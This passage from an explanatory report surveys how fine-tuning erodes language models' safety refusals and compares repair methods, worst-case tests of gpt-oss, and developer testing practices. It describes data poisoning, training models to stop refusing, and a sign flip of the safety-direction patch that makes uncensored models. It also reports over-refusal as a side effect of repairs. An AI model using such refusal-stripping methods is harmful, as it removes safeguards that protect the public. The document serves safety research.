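Two older methods, Vaccine and Booster, are designed specifically to keep a model safe when it is later fine-tuned. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety tuning so that the model keeps refusing even after fine-tuning shifts them. Booster simulates small steps of harmful training and reduces their effect. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines the two. As *Antibody* (2026) notes, the developer applies such methods only once, however many people later fine-tune the model.

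Booster and Vaccine, two methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning, don't reliably work. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to classify film reviews, with 5% harmful examples in the data. The model then gave harmful replies to 42.5% of harmful prompts without either method, 46.4% with Booster and 57.5% with Vaccine. Both methods did help Qwen3.5-9B on the classification tasks.

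### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest option is to mix some refusals into the fine-tuning dataset. The common advice that they should make up about 3% of the data comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They took 2,000 harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe replies, and checked the replies by hand. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

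After the 7B LLaMA model was fine-tuned without safety examples, researchers read 50 of its replies to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its replies much less harmful and changed its accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by less than half a point. With 2,000, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") gave less protection against requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

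The gradient argument from earlier helps to explain why a few percent can be enough. If safety examples make up a share $s$ of the data, one training step changes the safety loss by about

$$-\eta\left[(1-s)\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}} + s\,\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2\right]$$

The last term always lowers the loss. It is tiny while the model refuses reliably, because the safety gradient is then close to zero. As refusals weaken, the gradient grows, and the safety examples counteract the damage more strongly because this term contains the gradient's square. With 3% safety examples in dataset A from the two-weight example, the terms balance once the safety gradient has grown to about 32 times its starting size, assuming its direction stays the same. Mixing in safety examples therefore mainly limits the damage rather than preventing it.

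Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a model that already refused them. They safety-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Adding safety examples equal to 5% of the data cut harmful replies from 76.7% to 5.8% and lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 22.4% to 21.4%.

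### Treating safety as an earlier task

Researchers in continual learning study how to teach a network a new task without losing an old one. Alssum and colleagues adapted six of their methods, with safety as the old task. The one they recommend is Dark Experience Replay, or DER. Before fine-tuning, the maker runs the safety-tuned model on a small set of harmful prompts and stores its logits $z$, the scores it gives every possible next token. During fine-tuning, the maker minimizes

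$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current logits on a stored prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary safety examples show the model only which reply to give. The logits also preserve how strongly it preferred that reply to the alternatives.

Another method, A-GEM, applies the gradient argument directly. It compares the task gradient with the gradient on stored safety examples, and if their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

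$$g' = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

For dataset A, the task gradient $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 2)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient $(-2, 1)$ is zero, so a small step no longer raises the safety loss.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on harmless data. EWC, the method in the last row, stores no examples and penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's importance for safety.

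| Method | Harmful replies, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Harmful replies, code | Accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER and A-GEM prevented nearly all of the damage to safety and lowered accuracy by at most about three points. DER worked better on poisoned data. On GSM8K, its rate of harmful output rose only to 2.3%, compared with 16.6% for A-GEM. However, after that poisoned run, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

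These results may slightly overstate how well the methods work. The team had done the safety tuning itself, so it could store examples from the same data. Someone who downloads an instruct model rarely has the developer's safety data and must find a substitute.

### Limits on the update and the trouble with averages

Some methods restrict how the weights may change. Lisa, for example, alternates between training on task data and safety data, and penalizes movement away from the most recent weights. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Lisa still reduced harmfulness when only a tenth of the steps used safety data.

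Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, protect the layers' outputs instead. They run the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses, record the inputs $X$ to a layer, and find the directions in which these inputs barely vary. A matrix $\Pi$ projects every weight update onto those directions, so that

$$(W + \Delta W\, \Pi)\,X \approx W X$$

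and the layer treats the recorded prompts almost as before. Its inputs may still shift when other weights change, so a penalty also keeps selected internal features near their original values. Peng and colleagues report lower harmfulness than competing methods on four models, with little loss of accuracy.

Many protective methods hold down the average safety loss over a set of prompts, and Entesari and Fazlyab argue that this is the wrong target. Suppose a model has ten harmful prompts, each with one safe reply, and fine-tuning changes the probability of that reply like this:

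| | Nine of the prompts | The tenth | Average safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 90% | 0.105 |
| After | 99% | 38% | 0.105 |

If a model improves slightly on nine prompts and gets much worse on a tenth, the improvements can offset the failure and leave the average unchanged. A person who sends the tenth prompt will still usually not get the safe reply. The problem remains even if no prompt improves. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that an average increase of at most $\mu$ allows a share $\alpha$ of prompts to get worse by more than $\tau$, as long as $\alpha\tau < \mu$.

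They therefore limit the share of prompts that get much worse. If $d_i$ is the increase in safety loss on prompt $i$, the requirement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \tau\,] \le \alpha$$

Gradient descent can't use a count that jumps from 0 to 1, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(d_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

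At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would push $g$ towards its limit too fast. If so, it adds the smallest correction that prevents this:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \nabla g\right), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa\, g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly the model may approach the limit.

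The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these values, the ramp simplifies to $10\max(d_i, 0)$, and the constraint limits the average worsening to 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that they can't offset damage to other prompts. This is strict enough to rule out the ten-prompt example. But it is still a limit on an average, and it gives a badly damaged prompt no more weight per unit of loss than a slightly damaged one.

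All the tests used poisoned data. When half of the GSM8K training data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's share of harmful replies from 35.0% to 63.7% and its accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%. With the constraint, the share of harmful replies was 36.0%, but accuracy reached only 26.7% and each training step took about twice as long.

### Projecting the update or adding a safety vector

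Repairs after fine-tuning are attractive because they need neither the maker's data nor the maker's help. SafeLoRA takes a finished LoRA update $\Delta W$ and, in selected layers, keeps only the part that lies in a "safe" subspace, which it derives from the difference between an aligned model's weights and an unaligned model's. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new update is

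$$\Delta W' = U U^\top \Delta W$$

This takes no training, but its effect varies widely. When Alssum and colleagues poisoned 10% of the GSM8K data, SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies from 76.7% to 24.4% without lowering accuracy. On the film reviews, it reduced them only from 78.3% to 72.4%. In Entesari and Fazlyab's GSM8K test, it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's harmful replies to 35.8%, but accuracy fell to 13.5%, lower than before the model was fine-tuned on arithmetic, apparently because the projection removed the new skill along with the harmful behavior.

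SafeLoRA nevertheless did well on the worst prompts, where the chance constraint was meant to help. Entesari and Fazlyab used a classifier to estimate how likely each reply was to be harmful. For both Qwen models and all three tasks, the 90th percentile of these estimates was lower with SafeLoRA than with their own method. The argument against averages is sound, but these experiments don't show that their method protects the worst prompts better than SafeLoRA's simple projection.

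RESTA adds something to the variant instead of taking something away. Someone first trains a copy of the instruct model to be unsafe. Subtracting the copy's weights $\tilde\theta$ from the instruct model's gives a safety vector, and the repair adds a multiple of it to the variant:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{variant}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \tilde\theta)$$

For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the instruct model, 0.44 in the unsafe copy and 0.47 in the variant, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a repaired weight of 0.50. The same vector works for any variant of the same parent, though how well it works depends on the variant.

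A maker who plans to compress the variant by rounding its values can repair its safety in the same step. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the rounding so that activations for harmless inputs stay where they were, while those for harmful inputs move back to the same side as in the original model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca with 5% harmful examples, this cut the harmful score from 40.4% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than a point. The process takes about 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

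### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi tried to repair the variants from their audit with a Safety Direction Adapter. It needs one short calculation per parent model:

1. Run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record the activations in each layer at the end of the prompt.
2. In each layer, subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the layer's safety direction $v$.
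3. Store a change for the matrices that write to that layer's output, and add it to any variant of the same parent.

The change is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

The patch $\Delta W$ has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of $v$. For an input $x$, the patched matrix produces $Wx + \lambda v\,(v^\top W x)$. The part of the output along $v$ grows by a factor of $1 + \lambda$, and the part perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful becomes 20% stronger. The patch has the same form as a LoRA adapter, so users can attach and remove it with standard software.

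The table gives the average change, in points, on each of the audit's four scales after patching. A fall in acceptance means a model refuses more harmless requests.

| Variants of | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger patch | +12.2 | +26.8 | −21.8 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
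| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The eight small Llama variants, which include Meta's pretrained model, had an average safety score of 50.9, 4.9 points below the instruct model's 55.8. The patch raised their average by 8.5 points to 59.3, above the instruct model's score. It also raised the safety score of the small Qwen variants, which had lost no safety on average. The patch therefore makes models more inclined to refuse, whether or not they have lost any safety, rather than restoring what fine-tuning removed.

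On Qwen, the trade-offs are worse. The stronger patch, which applies one direction to all layers at $\lambda = 1$, left the small variants answering only 4.6% of the harmless requests. The milder patch avoided this at 1.7 billion parameters, but at 27 billion it lowered acceptance and general ability more than it improved results on safety and cyber misuse.

Even among the small Llama models, three of the eight scored worse on the four scales combined after patching, which the average does not show. For one of these, Vikhr-Instruct, acceptance rose 1.2 points instead of falling 4.8 when step 2 used a different set of harmless prompts, so part of the side effect comes from how the direction is calculated.

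RESTA raised safety by less on the same Llama models (5.9 points) but also raised acceptance by 1.6 points, and the two repairs tied on the combined score. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance by 13.8. The differences between these repairs are uncertain because the three judges often disagreed. If only one judge were used, the Safety Direction Adapter's safety gain on the small models could become a loss.

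### SafeTune's comparison of repairs

Developers of repair methods usually test them on their own damaged models with their own judges. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built the SafeTune library to compare these methods under one protocol. They fine-tuned four instruct models on harmless data from up to five fields and averaged refusal rates over seven tests of harmful requests. The average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on programming lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

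The table shows refusal rates for three kinds of repair in four of these combinations. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning while removing conflicts between the task and safety gradients, much as A-GEM does. NPO trains the model after fine-tuning to avoid a set of harmful answers.

| Model and data | Instruct model | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
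| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Adding a safety vector takes seconds and was enough when fine-tuning had damaged safety only slightly, but methods that need hours of training did better when the damage was severe. However, a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests when its parent refused 78.1% may be refusing almost everything, and this average doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

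In the SafeTune results, seven protective methods, including Lisa, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families. Lisa did very well in Alssum and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they first gave their models extra safety tuning with suitable data. Each SafeTune result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

The strength of a repair matters as much as the choice of method. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Applying a safety vector at full strength lowered the rate further, to 13.5%, and ruined the model's medical accuracy. At a fifth of that strength, refusal rose to 72.0% and accuracy hardly changed. A repair can also look complete on general tests when it isn't. A repaired loan-assessment model refused 97.5% of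 ordinary harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its answers to adversarial lending prompts still showed bias, compared with 66.7% originally.

Seth and colleagues made all of these damaged models themselves. They don't know whether their advice on choosing a repair also works for a variant made by someone else, with an unknown history.

### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

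Adding safety examples, restricting the weight update and attaching a safety patch all depend on the fine-tuner's cooperation, so they address only the accidental loss of refusals. Someone determined to remove a model's refusals will not use these methods, and can detach a patch that someone else has attached.

Some repairs could help people remove refusals. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 in the adapter's formula deletes the safety direction from the output, which is a standard way to make an uncensored model. Han and Takahashi therefore favour a staged release of their directions. They did not test the patch against people who can edit the weights.

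Only protection built in before release could work without the fine-tuner's cooperation, and the evidence for it is weak. TAR, a method designed to make safeguards resist tampering, was one of the seven that barely beat ordinary fine-tuning in SafeTune's comparison. The training data in that comparison were harmless, and nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that no certificate can yet reliably show that a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, merging or compression by somebody else.

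## What a developer's safety tests say about later variants

Most variants come with no safety results of their own. The developer has tested the parent model, though, and it is tempting to treat those results as evidence about the variant too. The reasoning would go like this:

1. In the developer's tests, the parent rarely fulfilled harmful requests.
2. The tests are a fair sample of the harmful requests people will send.
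3. A variant responds to harmful requests much as its parent does.
4. Therefore, the variant will rarely fulfil harmful requests.

A safety test can be an unreliable guide even to the model it was run on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two tests of how gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, handles requests involving non-violent crime. Its output was safe 100% of the time on the standard test and 69.2% of the time on a newer one with longer, more realistic conversations.

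But the third premise fails for variants. In the SafeTune experiments, Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on programming data, and Meta's tests of the original model could not have revealed this. Toh and Jain (2026) argue more generally in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a model that passed its evaluation can have derivatives that would not have passed, and that nobody has to evaluate these derivatives before people use them.

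Toh and Jain also write that an evaluation of the parent "says little about its derivatives". Their evidence is mostly that people can strip out safety tuning for a few hundred dollars. That refutes the claim that every variant of a safe model is safe, but it doesn't show how well the parent's results predict a typical variant's behavior.

The toxicity rates published by Hawkins and colleagues give a rough estimate of how well a parent model's rate predicts its variant's. Across their twelve community variants, the correlation is about 0.64, so the parent's rate accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in the variants' rates. Across the six models they fine-tuned on Dolly, the correlation is about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A developer's test therefore seems moderately informative about variants whose makers changed little, and close to useless after a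 fine-tune that changes a lot.

The results still apply to people who run the developer's weights unchanged, and these may well be the majority for a popular model.

### Tendencies and abilities

Some safety tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses a request for malware. Others measure what it is able to do, such as whether it can write malware that works. For a dangerous task, the probability that a model gives useful help is

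$$P(\text{useful help}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests for a certain kind of attack and succeeds in half of the cases where it complies, so it gives useful help 1% of the time. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 98%, it will give useful help 49% of the time. But if the model succeeds in only 1% of the cases where it complies, it will give useful help less than 1% of the time even at 98% compliance.

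A model's compliance is much easier to change than its ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that after OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer hard science questions about as well as before. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the score gave no information about what it knew. After further training for compliance and biology, it scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

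The same team also trained the model on hacking puzzles. The model had never refused these, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. Its score on the hardest set rose only slightly, within the margin of error.

The merges by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern too, since their toxicity scores changed far more than their scores for hazardous knowledge.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that developers can make a lasting difference by leaving a whole scientific field out of the pretraining data, because a model can't learn a field from a few examples. Some models trained this way resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The effects of filtering out toxic text or examples of compliance did not last in the same way. For safeguards that developers add after pretraining,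 the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps.

Removing text on a topic from the training data does not always prevent a model from answering questions about it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities and no such reduction. A model that knows nothing about a topic may also answer well if someone puts a textbook chapter into the prompt. A test of ability without documents or a search tool can therefore underestimate how much help people will get from the model.

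Abilities can also change a great deal with enough training. The Chinese company Moonshot continued training its open-weight model Kimi K3 and announced the result, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
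| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without removing hacking-related data | 90.5% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from the later stages of training for the released version but kept general coding tasks. The score still rose by 47.7 points, more than four fifths of the rise when the data was left in. Anyone who relied on K3's results to judge K3.1 Pro would have badly underestimated its ability to write exploits.

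Kimi's launch post describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains on a model with about three trillion parameters, which few makers of community variants could afford. So an ability test of the parent model is probably still a decent guide to what a hobbyist's fine-tune can do, but a weaker one to what a well-funded company can make from the same weights.

### The pretrained model as a safety floor

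Although refusals are easy to lose, Hu and colleagues propose a limit on how unsafe a merge can be. They call the pretrained, or base, model the "Safety Floor" and argue that any merge of it with its instruct model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They argue that publishing the merge adds no new risk because the pretrained model is already public.

Their own measurements don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on the toxicity benchmark, where higher is safer, while the pretrained model scored 60.3. All nine Gemma merges also scored slightly higher for hazardous knowledge than either of the models they came from. These gaps are small and may be noise, particularly as every merge answered the same questions, but no merge should fall below a floor that holds by definition.

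The argument assumes that mixing two models gives a result somewhere between them. If $h(\theta)$ is the rate of harmful output of a model with weights $\theta$, the claim is that

$$h\big((1-a)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + a\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}\big) \le h(\theta_{\text{pretrained}})$$

for every mix $a$ between 0 and 1. This would follow if $h$ fell steadily along the line from the pretrained model to the instruct model. Neural networks don't guarantee that, and the capabilities of the merges show that it isn't generally true of their behaviour. Some merges scored higher on knowledge tests than both of the models that went into them.

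Fine-tuning is harder to bound, because it can move the weights off this line in any direction. In the Oxford study, 12 fine-tuned models had a parent family with a known pretrained toxicity rate, and three of them were above it:

| Fine-tuned model | Pretrained rate | Fine-tuned rate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Dolly | 5.0% | 8.8% | +3.8 (2.4 to 5.2) |
| Gemma-2B, SFT-D1_chosen-orca | 5.0% | 6.7% | +1.7 (0.4 to 3.0) |
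| Llama-2-7B, chat_uncensored | 9.2% | 10.0% | +0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) |

The intervals treat the two sets of outputs as independent samples. Only the Dolly result would remain significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons, but one clear case is enough to show that fine-tuning can leave a model worse than its pretrained version. The Dolly result also held on both large groups of prompts. Gemma-2B's rate on the severe prompts was 8.7% for the pretrained model and 14.6% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and its rate on the random prompts was 1.3% and 3.7%. Dolly is a harmless dataset, so this can happen without anyone trying to make the model worse.

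The pretrained model is not a very plausible safety floor for compliance with harmful requests either. It only continues text, so it doesn't reliably answer them. A variant trained to follow every instruction will answer them, and its answers will probably be better.

Still, a person who has the skill to fine-tune and wants a model without refusals gains little from someone else's merge or uncensored variant, because they could have made one from the pretrained weights. Merging doesn't even require a graphics processor. This weaker claim is only about what determined people could already do. It doesn't help predict how a given variant will behave, so it is no use to a shop that installs a customer-service variant and finds that it insults people.

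Even the weaker claim holds only if the pretrained weights are public and later training did not add much dangerous ability. Microsoft, for example, did not release the pretrained weights for the Phi models in the Oxford study. K3.1 Pro fails the second condition because it solves more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3, so access to K3 was no substitute for it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

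A developer can avoid the faulty premise by also testing modified versions of its model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

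The team made versions of the model that no longer refused, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on severe risks also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but the team left this area out because it considered the model far from dangerous there. The team did not publish the modified weights.

The researchers then compared these versions with two kinds of existing model. They used OpenAI's closed model o3 to gauge absolute danger, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. They used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as a baseline for what anyone could already download.

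In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and lower on the others. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. The modified model was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests some existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

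Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level in cybersecurity. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, had commented on the method beforehand and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

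### What a worst-case test can't show

The name "worst-case" promises more than any such test can deliver. Let $M$ be all the modifications a realistic attacker could make, and $C(m)$ the dangerous ability of the model after modification $m$. The developer would like to know the maximum of $C$ over $M$, but can only try a few modifications $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and

$$\max_{i \le k} C(m_i) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M} C(m)$$

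The most dangerous model the testers produce sets a lower bound on how dangerous later variants could be. If they don't produce a dangerous model, that shows only that they couldn't do it with the methods they used.

How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI used its own best training methods, and few attackers in 2025 could have done better. But Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings. Their training datasets were fairly small and left out some skills, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't try training it on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Attackers can also wait for better methods, since the weights remain available. The large gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and may have had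 less room to improve.

The team didn't give the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This apparent flaw makes the test more cautious because it exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

Comparing a new release with existing models has a more serious problem, which Wallace and colleagues point out themselves. If a release is acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last one, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking unreasonable. Moonshot's figures show how quickly the reference point can move. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the exploit tasks, which looks unremarkable because, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already solved 85.7%. But 81% is far higher than the score of K3, which was released only a few months earlier.

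The gpt-oss study also covers only the harms OpenAI chose. According to OpenAI's model card, testing should ideally reflect "the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model", but the company tested modified versions only for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The scores for hateful content, jailbreaks, bias and health questions are for the released model. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 at its highest reasoning setting. A clinic that fine-tunes the model on its own records can't assume that the score still holds. Tests showing that the model can't help much with a bioweapon don't measure whether it now gives bad advice about drug doses.

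Ordinary variants need a different kind of test. A developer could fine-tune its model on several popular harmless datasets, with a few random seeds each, and publish the range of compliance, toxicity and over-refusal. SafeTune's experiments come close to this for four models. The Oxford team's Dolly runs showed that cost is hardly an obstacle for small models. The results wouldn't establish that any particular variant is safe, but makers could learn from them how easily fine-tuning weakens the parent's refusals and which kinds of data need extra care.

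### Which developers test modified versions

Very few developers have published tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten organizations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face that released a language model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model from that year. They found tests of modified versions for gpt-oss and none for the other nine:

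| Developer | Model or family | Reported tests of modified versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes, in a separate paper |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Google | Gemma 3 | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-Nano | No |
| IBM | Granite-3.3 | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | No |
| LG | EXAONE-Deep | No |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | No |

Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run such tests without reporting them. None of the ten reported training meant to make safeguards resist tampering, though six said at least something about filtering or selecting data for safety.

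This may be partly because developers have no agreed test to run. Results vary with the training settings, and most research has looked only at fine-tuning, not at merging, compression or other changes. Casper and colleagues worry that without a common standard, developers could choose tests that superficial safeguards pass.

The review covers models released up to October 2025, so it can't show whether the developers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8 have done any better. The evidence on the 2026 releases is patchier, and outsiders ran some of the most informative tests.

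The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, before the model's weights came out. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development but failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

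The agencies tested K3 as Moonshot had built it, without extra training for misuse, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. As with gpt-oss and the hacking puzzles, there was little refusal for fine-tuning to remove. The result is therefore a reasonable estimate of what K3's users could do without fine-tuning, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what further training could add.

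Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, published an analysis of the model's hacking abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes that analysis and describes how little it takes to remove the model's refusals.

Moonshot was unusually open for a developer in reporting its comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro, and Maier suggests that others could report similar comparisons. But Moonshot made both versions itself, and the comparison measures the effect of removing data before release. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an outsider would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

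## Release decisions, documentation and law

Very few developers report tests of modified versions, and very few makers of variants publish safety results. Who should act depends partly on what each party can see. The table covers developers, makers of variants, regulators, hosting sites such as Hugging Face, and deployers (the companies or people who put a model to use).

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see | Main duties now |
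|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training data, safety tests and download counts | What people train the model on | In the EU, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, plus risk assessment for the most powerful models |
| Maker of a variant | Their own data and training settings | The parent's safety data | The parent's licence, and rarely anything else |
| Hosting site | The files, the model card and the declared parent | How people use the files on their own computers | Its own content policy and general law on illegal content |
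| Deployer | Their users' requests and complaints | The variant's training data, unless its maker published them | Depends on the use |
| Regulator | Published models and whatever companies must hand over | Private variants | In the EU, supervising providers of general-purpose models |

The maker of a variant is in the best position to notice accidental damage, because they have both the parent and the variant, know what they trained on, and can still discard the result. Yet they have almost no duties. A deployer can test for damage later, but by then they may have built a product on the model, and without the training data they can't tell what caused a bad result. The parent model's developer can't test variants that don't exist yet, but it could make everyone else's tests much easier by publishing its safety prompts, settings and scores for the parent.

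### Model cards and records of the parent

Most makers whose models have a recorded parent publish a model card, but few mention safety on it. The Oxford team found no safety results for any of its twelve variants. Han and Takahashi found safety mentioned on 11% of cards, but the share among all variants is probably lower because they used a keyword search.

A safety score on a model card is only useful if the card also names the exact parent model, the prompts and the judge, and gives the parent's score on the same test. If Hugging Face required a score on every card without these details, many of the scores would be worthless. One maker could test only 35 prompts, find no change and honestly report that the model is as safe as its parent. Another might use a judge that counts one-letter answers as harmful.

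The site could also test popular variants itself. By its own count last summer, nearly all downloads went to about 44,000 models. That is a lot to test, but many of them aren't language models, and running a few hundred prompts on a small model doesn't take long. Testing only popular variants would miss private and rarely downloaded ones, but it would cover most of what people download from the site.

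Records of the parent model are also unreliable, as the probable mix-ups in Han and Takahashi's audit suggest. The site holds both models' weights, so it could check a declared parent by measuring how much the two sets of weights differ. This would catch many mistakes, but it wouldn't show what data the maker used.

### Licences

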